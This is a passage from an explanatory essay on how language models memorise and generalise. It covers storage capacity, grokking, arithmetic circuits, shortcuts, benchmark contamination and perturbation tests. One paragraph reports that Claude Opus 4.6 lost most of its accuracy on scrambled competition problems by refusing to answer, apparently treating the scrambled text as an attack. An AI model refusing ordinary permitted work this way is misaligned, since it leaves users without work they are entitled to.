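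Large language models clearly both memorise and generalise, since they can give the past tense of "go" and also form one for a verb that wasn't in their training data. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) studied how this is possible in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. In their mathematical model, most training examples follow a rule and the rest have random answers. The examples aren't labelled as one kind or the other, and the network has to recall the random answers and apply the rule to new cases. They found that a network with enough spare capacity can do both at once. How well it does depends on the design of the network and on how strongly training penalises large parameters. The trade-off in Barron and White's experiments therefore probably reflects their tiny models and how they were trained more than a general law.

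### Eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens

A model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes) at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 16 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. If it trains on a trillion tokens of English, at about four characters per token and one bit per character, the training text contains around 4 trillion bits. At the higher capacity, the model can store less than 1% of that, or about one bit for every 35 tokens.

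The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact capacity. Even if the model could use all 16 bits of every parameter for storage, the text would be about 30 times too big. The conclusion doesn't depend much on repetition in the data either. If nine-tenths of the text were copies of the other tenth, that tenth would still be 14 times the model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter. Real models are often even less able to store their training data. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens.

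So the model can't store all of its training text, and any success it has across the whole text must come largely from learning regularities. It may still have memorised the common parts word for word, but the calculation doesn't show which parts those are.

The calculation gives a very different result for any one part of the data. The table compares the trillion tokens with a large fine-tuning set (examples for further training on a particular skill) and a typical benchmark.

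| What the model would store | Bits | Share of capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | Share at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion tokens of training text | 4 trillion | 139 times too big | 250 times too big |
| A million fine-tuning examples of 500 tokens | 2 billion | 7% | 12.5% |
| 10,000 benchmark questions with solutions, 200 tokens each | 8 million | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| Only the answers, if each question has four options | 20,000 | under 0.0001% | about 0.0001% |

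The model could store the whole benchmark thousands of times over. Even an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a model whose own parameters stay fixed, could store the answers. One that Tan and colleagues trained for a model with half a billion parameters had 550,000 parameters and stored about 1.4 million bits, as much information as the answers to nearly 700,000 four-option questions.

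A model may not use all its capacity to memorise, and fine-tuning usually goes through the examples only a few times. How much a model memorises also depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues taught the same adapter three-digit addition in two ways. One version learned to imitate given answers, while the other tried its own answers and was rewarded for correct ones. At equal accuracy, the imitating version had stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples. The amount either version had memorised therefore can't be inferred from its accuracy and size.

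The argument from size therefore applies to ten-digit addition and to the training data as a whole. We cannot use it to tell whether a model has memorised a particular benchmark, or the few thousand examples from which it seems to have learned a skill.

### Is a network that memorises also computing?

One objection is that the contrast between storing and computing makes no sense for neural networks. No part of a network lists questions with their answers. To recall Anya Forger's birthday, a model multiplies and adds millions of numbers, many of which also help it recall other facts. On this view, memorising is a kind of computing, so the conclusion that a network "computes at least some of its answers" is trivial.

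The objection describes the mechanism correctly. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on several random facts about each subject. They found that a subject's embedding, the list of numbers that initially represents it, is roughly a sum of several lists, one for each fact. The feed-forward network then extracts the fact that the question asks for. To test this, they kept the feed-forward network unchanged and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded different facts. The model still answered correctly, so the feed-forward network had evidently learned a general way of selecting facts.

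Levesque's Book A is a lookup table, even though looking something up in it also takes a procedure, because it gets longer with every question it covers. The same criterion works for networks. If the answers are random, no rule can replace them, so the storage they need grows in proportion to their number, however the network encodes them. If they follow a rule, the network can cover more questions without storing more. In Ravfogel and colleagues' network, every new subject needs its own embedding, but the part that selects facts hardly has to grow.

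Experiments with looped models also support the distinction between recall and reasoning, because looping helps reasoning more than recall. These models run the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applies the biography test to them, and as *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) notes, looping doesn't raise their capacity above the usual 2 bits or so per parameter. In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026), looping improved mathematical reasoning but did little for commonsense questions that depend on world knowledge.

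For many answers, a model infers part and stores the rest. Li gives the example of the year an institution was founded. A model that knows the plausible range, about 500 years, needs only 9 bits to store the exact year, and a model that can narrow the range further needs even fewer.

The objection does affect what counts as evidence of intermediate results. A network processes its hidden states layer by layer even when it is only recalling a random fact, so layer-by-layer processing doesn't show that it computed an intermediate result, such as the identity of Bob's mother. Memorised facts also don't form a visible table, so failing to find one inside a network doesn't show that it worked the answer out.

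## Solving a problem without storing answers or following the expected steps

A network that hasn't stored an answer may compute it differently from the way a person would. At school, people learn to add 27 and 35 by carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. A network could get 62 in at least three other ways without using a table of sums.

To add 27 and 35, a network could use another exact algorithm, one that is always right but has different intermediate results, such as 30 + 35 = 65 and then 65 − 3 = 62. It could also combine partial rules. If one rule favours numbers that end in 2 and another favours numbers from 55 to 64, only 62 fits both, although neither rule performs addition. Or it could reuse pieces of calculations from its training data. If 27 + 5 = 32 and 32 + 30 = 62 were both common there, the network could join them, but it would fail on a sum with unfamiliar pieces. Researchers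 have found signs of all three methods in transformers.

### Adding by turning a circle

The best understood case is modular addition, in which numbers return to zero when they reach a fixed value, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where 70 + 60 is 17 because 130 is 17 more than 113.

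A person would probably add the numbers to get 130, then subtract 113. The network instead places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Beckmann and Queloz contrast this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line. A circle suits the task better because a full turn returns to the start.

The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The network's embedding supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb. Its attention and feed-forward parts then combine them as in two identities from school trigonometry:

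cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With k = 14, for example, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a turn. Ignoring whole turns, 70 is at 76/113 of a turn and 60 is at 49/113. These add up to 125/113, or 12/113 without the whole turn, which is the position of 17.

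One circle isn't enough to separate 17 from every wrong answer. On this one, 25 is only 1/113 of a turn from 17 and scores 0.998, so the network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with k = 35, 25 is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, 17 would get a total of 5 and 25 would get about 1.4.

The network does compute intermediate results, a sine and a cosine for each of the five circles, but the expected one, 130, isn't among them. The numbers 130 and 17 are the same point on every circle, so these ten values are identical for both. Nanda and colleagues checked that the network depends on these values. When they removed everything except the five frequencies from the output scores, the network's error (loss) fell by 70%. When they removed the ten values from the output of the feed-forward part, the network did worse than random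 guessing.

### The network had room for the table

This network has about 227,000 parameters. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 answers of 6.8 bits each, or about 87,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the network could store the table five times over. Its size therefore gives no reason to expect it to learn a rule, and it didn't learn one at first.

Nanda and colleagues trained the model on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right but nearly all the others wrong. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to almost 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

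*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that accuracy on the training pairs can't show whether a network has memorised the answers or learned a rule. Nanda and colleagues could tell the difference because they knew which five frequencies the trained network's method uses. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network performed with those frequencies removed and with only those frequencies kept.

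For the first 1,400 passes, the network was learning the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing those frequencies hurt its performance on the training pairs more and more, yet the intact network's results hardly changed on either training pairs or new ones. It was changing its method for questions it already answered correctly. It lost the memorised answers only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when it began to get new pairs right.

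The cause seems to be weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that many training methods include. The trigonometric method needs smaller parameters than the memorised answers do, so the penalty kept pushing the networks towards it after they had stopped making training errors. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never grokked. With more training data, they learned the rule without a delay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes two competing circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, and assumes that no others matter much for this task. Which circuit the network ends up using depends on the penalty, the amount of data and, as Song and Ye found, how fast the network can memorise.

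### Tracking a switch without following it

Some tasks, such as tracking the state of an automaton, seem to consist entirely of sequential steps. An automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of states that reads symbols one at a time and changes state by a fixed rule. For example, a light switch is an automaton if 1 means "flip" and 0 means "leave it". If the light starts off, the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 turns it on, leaves it on, turns it off and turns it on again. For a hundred symbols, the obvious method takes a hundred steps, and each step depends on the result of the previous one.

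A quicker way is to count the 1s, because the light is on if the count is odd. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single transformer layer can do this. Attention counts the 1s across all the symbols at once, and the feed-forward part computes whether the count is odd. For 1, 0, 1, 1 the count is 3, so the method finds that the light is on without computing whether it was on after the second symbol.

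Counting fails when order matters. For example, swapping the left and middle cups on a table and then the middle and right ones gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order. A network can still avoid going through the swaps one by one. It can work out the combined effect of each neighbouring pair of swaps, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes 7 rounds for 100 swaps. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that such a network would represent the overall change that each stretch of swaps makes, rather than the successive arrangements of the cups. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any automaton this way, with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length.

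They also trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. The networks can't have memorised the answers, because they saw at most a million sequences, and even two symbols allow about 10^30 sequences of that length. They also can't have computed the hundred changes of state one per layer, because they had at most 16 layers.

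Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts because they need fewer layers than the task has steps. A shortcut in this sense can be perfectly correct, but the ones the trained networks learned were also unreliable. On the switch task, accuracy fell when 1s were rarer or more common than in training, especially for counts that had seldom appeared. We would expect this if the networks count the 1s. The feed-forward part has to learn which counts are odd, and 99.8% of random sequences of 100 symbols contain between 35 and 65 ones, so it is trained on almost no examples with 80. Such a network computes the count but has in effect memorised a small table of odd and even numbers. Recurrent networks, which do update a state symbol by symbol, stayed at 100%. Liu and colleagues didn't fully analyse how their transformers work internally, so the evidence for counting is mostly this pattern of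 errors.

### A bag of partial rules

These small networks each learned one task, but general-purpose language models pick up arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether these models learn an algorithm or memorise. They examined four models with openly available parameters on questions such as "226 − 68 =". The models were Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

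Parameter count also can't show whether a model calculates sums or recalls stored answers. In the smaller Llama 3, numbers up to 1,000 are single tokens. About 500,000 additions have a total in that range, and a table of them would take 5 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store about 3,000 copies of that table.

Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of one component at a time with its output for a different question, and found that few components affected the answer. In each layer of the second half of the network, 200 neurons (units of the feed-forward part), about 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough for correct answers.

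For each of the four operations, the researchers could match 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to a simple rule. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as an even first number. For 226 − 68, several rules each raise the score of the correct answer, 158, a little, and together they put it ahead of every other number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

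Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the questions that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other questions. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit the question brought accuracy close to zero. The models had slightly more matching neurons for the questions they got wrong than for those they got right, so their mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules. On the questions they got wrong, the matching neurons raised the correct answer's score by less.

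Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many points in its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could also look for something like grokking, but they found none. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic already used the rules, and the final set of rules built up gradually.

One weakness is that the researchers wrote the list of rules themselves. They counted a neuron as following a rule if there was enough overlap between the questions that activated it most strongly and the questions the rule covers. A neuron can pass that test and still be part of a more systematic method.

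### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models can add without storing answers or following the expected steps. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

Researchers found that the hidden state for a number has one part that grows linearly with the number and other parts that move around circles, repeating every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix. The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, and the one with period 2 encodes whether the number is odd. To add 37 and 45 on the circle with period 10, a model can add 7/10 of a turn to 5/10, which leaves 2/10 after a full turn, so the answer ends in 2. On the circle with period 100, 37/100 and 45/100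 of a turn make 82/100, so the last two digits are 82.

The helix takes only nine numbers to describe: one for the line, and a sine and a cosine for each circle. To test whether the models use it, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model a sum, such as 12 + 45, and replaced the hidden state for the first number with the one for a different number, such as 37. They then measured how much the model's score for the new answer, 82, rose. Inserting GPT-J's real hidden state raised the score by up to 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose summary of the same size and 3.09 for a polynomial.

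In GPT-J, attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves the two numbers to the last token. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 then build a helix that represents the sum, and later feed-forward parts convert it into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after the similar method in Nanda and colleagues' network. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers' helices into one, and they say the Clock may be one of several methods working together. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama than in GPT-J. Other researchers have found one-layer transformers that do modular addition with a variant called Pizza, so even networks this simple have at least two ways to do it.

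The two accounts overlap. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 2 follows one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules, but one would also expect it in a model that represents numbers on a circle with period 10. The accounts differ on whether such neurons act as many separate rules or as parts of one procedure. In both, the model adds without carrying a 1 from the units to the tens.

Some other studies do find that models carry. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites work on models with about 7 billion parameters that add column by column and pass carries from one column to the next. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews evidence of separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as a single token. It also describes a model of addition in which noise sometimes pushes a carry signal over the boundary between two digits. This would explain why mistakes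 in ten-digit sums tend to be off by one.

More recent work supports the circles but makes them weaker evidence for any one method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) located the circles in Llama using only addition questions, then steered the model's answers to questions about cyclic concepts, such as months, by altering those circles. So the circles aren't specific to written sums. However, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models can end up with similar representations of numbers that function differently. In small models trained only on addition, the result depended on how the text was split into tokens. If a number spans several tokens, the model has to do modular addition for each one, and circles appear. If it fits in one token, several strategies work, and which one the model learns depends on details of the training method, so language models may not all add in the same way.

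### Matching familiar fragments

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for fragment matching in *Faith and Fate*. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 as they stood in 2023, so their results are dated. GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and ChatGPT got 55%. On logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and owns which pet, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the number of houses and attributes grew.

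Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on 1.8 million multiplications and, separately, on 41,000 puzzles. It was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions didn't change this. They also tried to induce grokking in multiplication by training on the data 60 times over, at a cost of $50,000, but saw no improvement on larger problems.

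To find out what GPT-3 had learned, "Faith and Fate" represents each calculation as a graph of intermediate results. In 7 × 49, for example, 7 × 9 gives 63, the 6 carries over to 7 × 4 = 28 to make 34, and the answer is 343. Parts of these graphs appeared far more often in the training data when the model got the test problem right than when it got it wrong. The models also picked up surface patterns, such as predicting the last digit of a product from the last digits of the two numbers. When the models wrote out their working for four-digit by two-digit multiplications, 82.3% of the correct answers came after working that contained an error.

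This is good evidence that those models lack a reliable general procedure, but weaker evidence that they match fragments. Multiplications with many zeros and small digits have common fragments and are also easier to calculate, so a model that calculated imperfectly could show the same correlation. Dziri and colleagues couldn't check whether the models were calculating because they had no access to the hidden states.

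Reusing fragments isn't a fault in itself, either, since school addition reuses the same hundred digit sums. The important question is whether a network can combine fragments in ways it hasn't seen. The tiny networks that add ten-digit numbers can, and other researchers have since trained small transformers to do long multiplication, so GPT-3's failure doesn't reveal a general limit of transformers.

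### The same problem in a different order

A later experiment shows that training data can determine whether a network works step by step. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained 12-layer transformers on problems such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, what is c?", with all arithmetic modulo 23. The networks had to answer without writing any intermediate steps.

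In one version, the equations always came in the order a person would solve them. The network trained on these problems solved every test problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although its training included none that long. Lin and colleagues traced information through the layers and found that the network computed each variable in turn and used the result for the next. Accuracy collapsed when they prevented tokens from using information from before the current equation, but quickly recovered when tokens could also use the previous equation.

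In the other version, the equations came in random order. The network trained on these got only about 40% of five-step problems right, and the order of the equations in the test made little difference. Lin and colleagues concluded that it was just adding and subtracting the numbers, as in 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. This gives the right answer here, whatever the order of the equations, but it fails if the second equation is b = 9 − a. Then b is 1 and c is 5, while a network that treats 9 − a like a − 9 gets 6 + 2 − 9 + 4 = 3.

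The next table gives this network's accuracy on problems in the natural order, by the number of equations that subtract a variable.

| Equations that subtract a variable | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| One | 83% | 33% | 20% |
| Two | 35% | 8% | 4% |

Such equations hardly affected the network that worked step by step, so they aren't too hard in themselves. That network was the one trained on a fixed order, although the survey by Pan and colleagues associates the shortcut with fixed templates. A fixed order makes stepwise work easy to learn because each equation uses the result of the one just before it. With a random order, the network must first work out which equation comes next.

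Lin and colleagues saw the same weakness in large models from 2024 that had to answer directly. GPT-4o solved nearly 100% of three-step problems when no equation subtracted a variable, but only about 30% when two did. It scored higher than that even on nine-step problems without such equations. They didn't look inside these models, so here the shortcut is an inference from the errors.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined CODI, one of the designs that feed hidden states back into the model. CODI computed every step on some tasks, computed only some of the steps on others, and broke down on others still. The outcome depended on how many steps the task had and whether they could be compressed.

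### What a network's size can establish

A network that is too small to store a table of every answer but still answers well must have compressed the task. Its size doesn't show which method it uses, because many methods are shorter than the table. For the switch with a hundred symbols, the table needs 2^100 bits, or about 10^30. The rule "Flip the state at every 1" fits on one line. Counting the 1s and looking up whether the count is odd or even takes one line and a 101-bit list. A network far too small for the table has room for either method. The two methods differ much more in how many consecutive steps they take than in how much space they need.

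An imperfect method, such as a bag of rules or chaining numbers, can be much shorter than the table too. But these methods fail on different questions. A network that counts is likely to fail on a sequence with 90 ones, but one that follows the switch is not. A network that chains numbers fails when an equation subtracts a variable, but one that computes each variable in turn does not.

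## Telling reasoning from memory by testing on new inputs

Researchers can test a model on questions that weren't in its training data without seeing inside it. Stored answers don't help with new questions, so a model that keeps getting them right must have some method that covers them. Much of the evidence on whether large language models reason or recall comes from such tests, and much of the disagreement is about whether the questions were new.

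### What a new question has to rule out

A model can get a test question right without a general method if it has seen the question, a near copy or many others of the same type, or if it guesses well.

The effect of seeing the questions themselves can be large. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on similar amounts of data, but for one copy they mixed in six whole benchmarks, three times over. That copy averaged 53% on the benchmarks, compared with 42% for the other. This kind of overlap also happens by accident. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. One of its training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test puzzles from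 the logic benchmark ZebraLogic, word for word. (The developers have since fixed this.)

Near copies are harder to find because most filters search for matching text. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that state the same task in other words or supply the key to solving it. They found at least one for every test problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the harder problems in CodeForces. No single published filter removed more than 6.5% of these near copies.

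They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half left out of training. It didn't rise on a related benchmark, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance there, so the comparison is weak. The model had apparently learned how to handle MuSR questions in particular.

Familiarity with a type of question can therefore help a model answer a new one. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) contrasts a model that has seen three grade-school maths questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to work out the next question, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern. Keeping whole question templates out of the training data guards against this.

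A model can also score well by guessing. When asked for the largest of thirty random numbers from 0 to 99, a model that always answers 99 is right 26% of the time. To reduce guessing on factual questions, researchers can drop those whose subject and answer often appear together in text.

### Three definitions of memorisation

Researchers also use the word "memorisation" for different things. Under verbatim extraction, a model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce the rest word for word when given the beginning. Counterfactual memorisation instead compares models that trained on an example x with otherwise similar models that didn't:

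memorisation of x = accuracy on x after training with x − accuracy on x after training without x

Under a third definition, a model has memorised a problem if it solves the problem but fails on a slightly altered version.

These definitions can give different verdicts on the same behaviour.

| What the model does | Verbatim extraction | Counterfactual memorisation | Sensitivity to small changes |
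|---|---|---|---|
| Continues a training page that counts from 1 to 100 | Memorised | Not memorised | Not memorised |
| Gives Anya Forger's birthday after reading many differently worded biographies | Not memorised | Memorised | Not memorised |
| Solves a new problem by chaining its numbers | Not memorised | Not memorised | Memorised |

A model can continue the counting page without having seen it, and it can also count from 101 to 200. It can learn the birthday of Anya Forger, one of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, only from her biographies. Even if it can't recite any of them, it still gives the right date when someone rewords the question.

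The last row describes the network that Lin and colleagues trained on equations in random order. It gets a new problem right when b = a − 3 but wrong when b = 9 − a. It has no stored answer to either, so testing with small changes can make a shortcut look like memory. Counterfactual memorisation is closest to the ordinary meaning of "memorisation", but measuring it directly requires training a model many times, which is too expensive for large models.

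### Training on a fraction of the problems

A coverage test compares the number of problems a model has seen with the number that exist. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on web text mixed with mathematical documents, some of which showed how to calculate the slope of a line through two points. For the points (2, 3) and (4, 9), the slope is (9 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 3. The coordinates were whole numbers from 0 to 99 and the two x-values had to differ, so there were 100 × 100 × 99 × 100 = 99 million possible problems.

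A typical training run included fewer than 3.5 million different problems, or less than 4% of the total. The model then solved 60% of test problems drawn from the whole range. Even if it had memorized the answer to every training problem, it must have solved at least 58% of the test problems that weren't in its training data.

So the model wasn't recalling answers to complete problems. But the slope depends only on the two differences, here 6 and 2, and the 99 million possible problems contain only 199 × 198 = 39,402 different pairs of differences. In 3.5 million examples, each pair would appear about 90 times on average, although pairs of very large differences would be rare. The training examples also included every step. There are only 10,000 ways to subtract one y-value from another, and each would appear about 350 times. A model could therefore recall the result of each step and write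 it down, much as the person with Levesque's Book B looks up sums of single digits.

Gu and colleagues also tested models on finding the largest of thirty numbers, a task with 10^60 possible inputs. A model with 70 million parameters reached 60% accuracy after seeing fewer than 3,500 different lists. Always answering 99 would be right only 26% of the time, so the model had learned more than a good guess. But the written solutions again break the task into familiar pieces. Each step compares the largest number so far with the next one, and 3,500 lists contain about 100,000 such comparisons, drawn from only 10,000 possible pairs of numbers.

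### Changing a familiar question slightly

Perturbation tests start from a question the model can answer and change details that shouldn't affect how to solve it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical altered set. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did.

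Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had got into the training data, which could explain why accuracy fell on the altered versions. Arithmetic errors may also explain part of the drop, since the altered questions contain somewhat larger numbers. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study.

Irrelevant information had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With details like this added, one small model's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data and aren't capable of genuine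 logical reasoning.

Those scores are now out of date. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions. The model answered 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions correctly. Changing the names and numbers made 18 correct answers wrong and five wrong answers correct. But GSM-Symbolic has been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on it.

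*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a repeat of the irrelevant-information test on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The original questions were never released, so the experimenters had an AI model write 945 new ones. Accuracy on these fell about as much as in 2024. They then had another AI model discard every question whose added clause a sensible reader might take into account, such as a second price for the same item. Accuracy on the remaining 117 questions fell by at most two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

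GPT-4o was in both studies, so better models alone can't explain the difference. Much of the original drop probably came from ambiguous questions. The sample is small, and the first AI checker kept 12% of the questions while a second kept 36%, but the drop was indistinguishable from zero in both sets. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which uses the same 100 original problems, distracting text caused a collapse only in GPT-4o mini.

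For grade-school questions, then, the gap has nearly closed. Results on harder material are mixed:

- Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled the text of competition problems in 13 ways, for example by reversing words, and usually told the models how to undo the change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about 50% for some smaller open models.
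- *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) covers predictions of what a program will output after small changes. Its measure of the effect was −19.52 for GPT-5.2 but slightly above zero for Gemini 3 Pro.
- *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of frontier models losing accuracy on altered competition problems. The alterations include ones that experts designed to mislead a model, so they don't show how often ordinary changes cause trouble.

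A drop in accuracy doesn't show that a model lacks a method for solving the problem. In Golikov and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, almost entirely because it refused to answer, perhaps because its safety training led it to treat scrambled text as an attack. Some open models scored zero when two problems alternated letter by letter, but they may have failed to recover the problem. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors alone reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions from 90% to 70%, even though the questions still required the same calculations.

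### Knights and knaves

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, devised a score based on how sensitive models are to small changes in a puzzle. Their puzzles involve knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knaves". A knight couldn't say what Bob says, so Bob is a knave, and since his statement is false, Ann is a knight. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave", he must be a knight, because a knave saying this would be telling the truth, and Ann must be a knave. The same kind of reasoning solves both puzzles, but a memorized answer to the first would be wrong for the second.

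The memorisation score is

(puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles

A model that solves 900 of 1,000 puzzles, but only 400 of those 900 after the puzzles are changed, scores 0.5, because it solved half of the 1,000 only in their original form. Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on puzzles involving two to eight people, with up to 1,000 puzzles for each number of people. Scores on the eight-person training puzzles were around 0.5, which suggests heavy memorisation.

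Yet the same training on puzzles with one number of people usually improved the models' accuracy on puzzles with a different number, even when the training examples gave only the answers. Although the memorisation score rose during training, the models got a smaller share of their solved puzzles wrong when those puzzles were changed.

This is possible because the score also depends on how many puzzles a model solves. A model that solves 20% of its training puzzles and fails on 90% of those after the change scores 0.18. If it later solves all of them and fails on half after the change, it scores 0.5, although it has become more reliable. A model can therefore have a high score while it is learning to reason.

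Xie and colleagues also reversed the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The reversed version is logically no harder, but solving it requires ignoring what "knight" normally means in these puzzles.

### Changing the rules of arithmetic

Altered-rule tests change a familiar rule so that recalling the usual answer leads to a mistake. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) alters short calculations from GSM8K in nine ways. For example, "+" might mean multiplication, so that 123 + 10 is 1,230, or every result might be 5 higher than usual. The model either has to infer the rule from worked examples or is given it in words.

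On arithmetic questions with changed rules, GPT-5 got 87.7% right after seeing 512 examples and 83.7% when given the rule without examples. About 20% of the questions have the same answer under the normal rules (2 + 2 is 4 even if "+" means multiplication), so a model that ignores the change gets about 20%. Weaker models did much worse than GPT-5, often because they gave the ordinary arithmetic answer.

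A control experiment helps explain these failures. With 512 examples, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got 44.5% right when the usual symbols had swapped meanings, but 99.6% when letters replaced the symbols, as in "5 A 4". It could infer the operation and carry it out, but often failed to override the usual meanings of symbols such as "+".

Some answers marked wrong were also reasonable, because many rules can fit a single example. Counting answers that followed another valid rule as correct raised GPT-5's accuracy by as much as 59 percentage points with one example, but made almost no difference with 16.

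A high score on an altered-rule test is hard to explain by memorised answers, because the usual answers are mostly wrong under the new rules. A low score is much weaker evidence of memorisation, because even people who know how to add might make mistakes if "+" meant "times".

### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can also try to find out which training documents an answer depends on, instead of devising new questions. Ruis and colleagues (2024) did this for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how the probability of an answer would change if a given document counted for more or less in training.

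For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a mostly different set of documents. For simple math questions, such as finding a slope, many of the influential documents showed how to solve that kind of problem, with a formula or code. The influential documents usually didn't contain the answer or the intermediate results. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers.

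This suggests that the models relied more on general procedures than on stored answers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because influence functions are approximations and Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the training data, which may have missed documents containing the answers. But they often found the answers to the factual questions under the same limits, so the contrast between the two kinds of question is better evidence than the failure to find the mathematical answers is on its own.

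### Why a right answer doesn't reveal the steps

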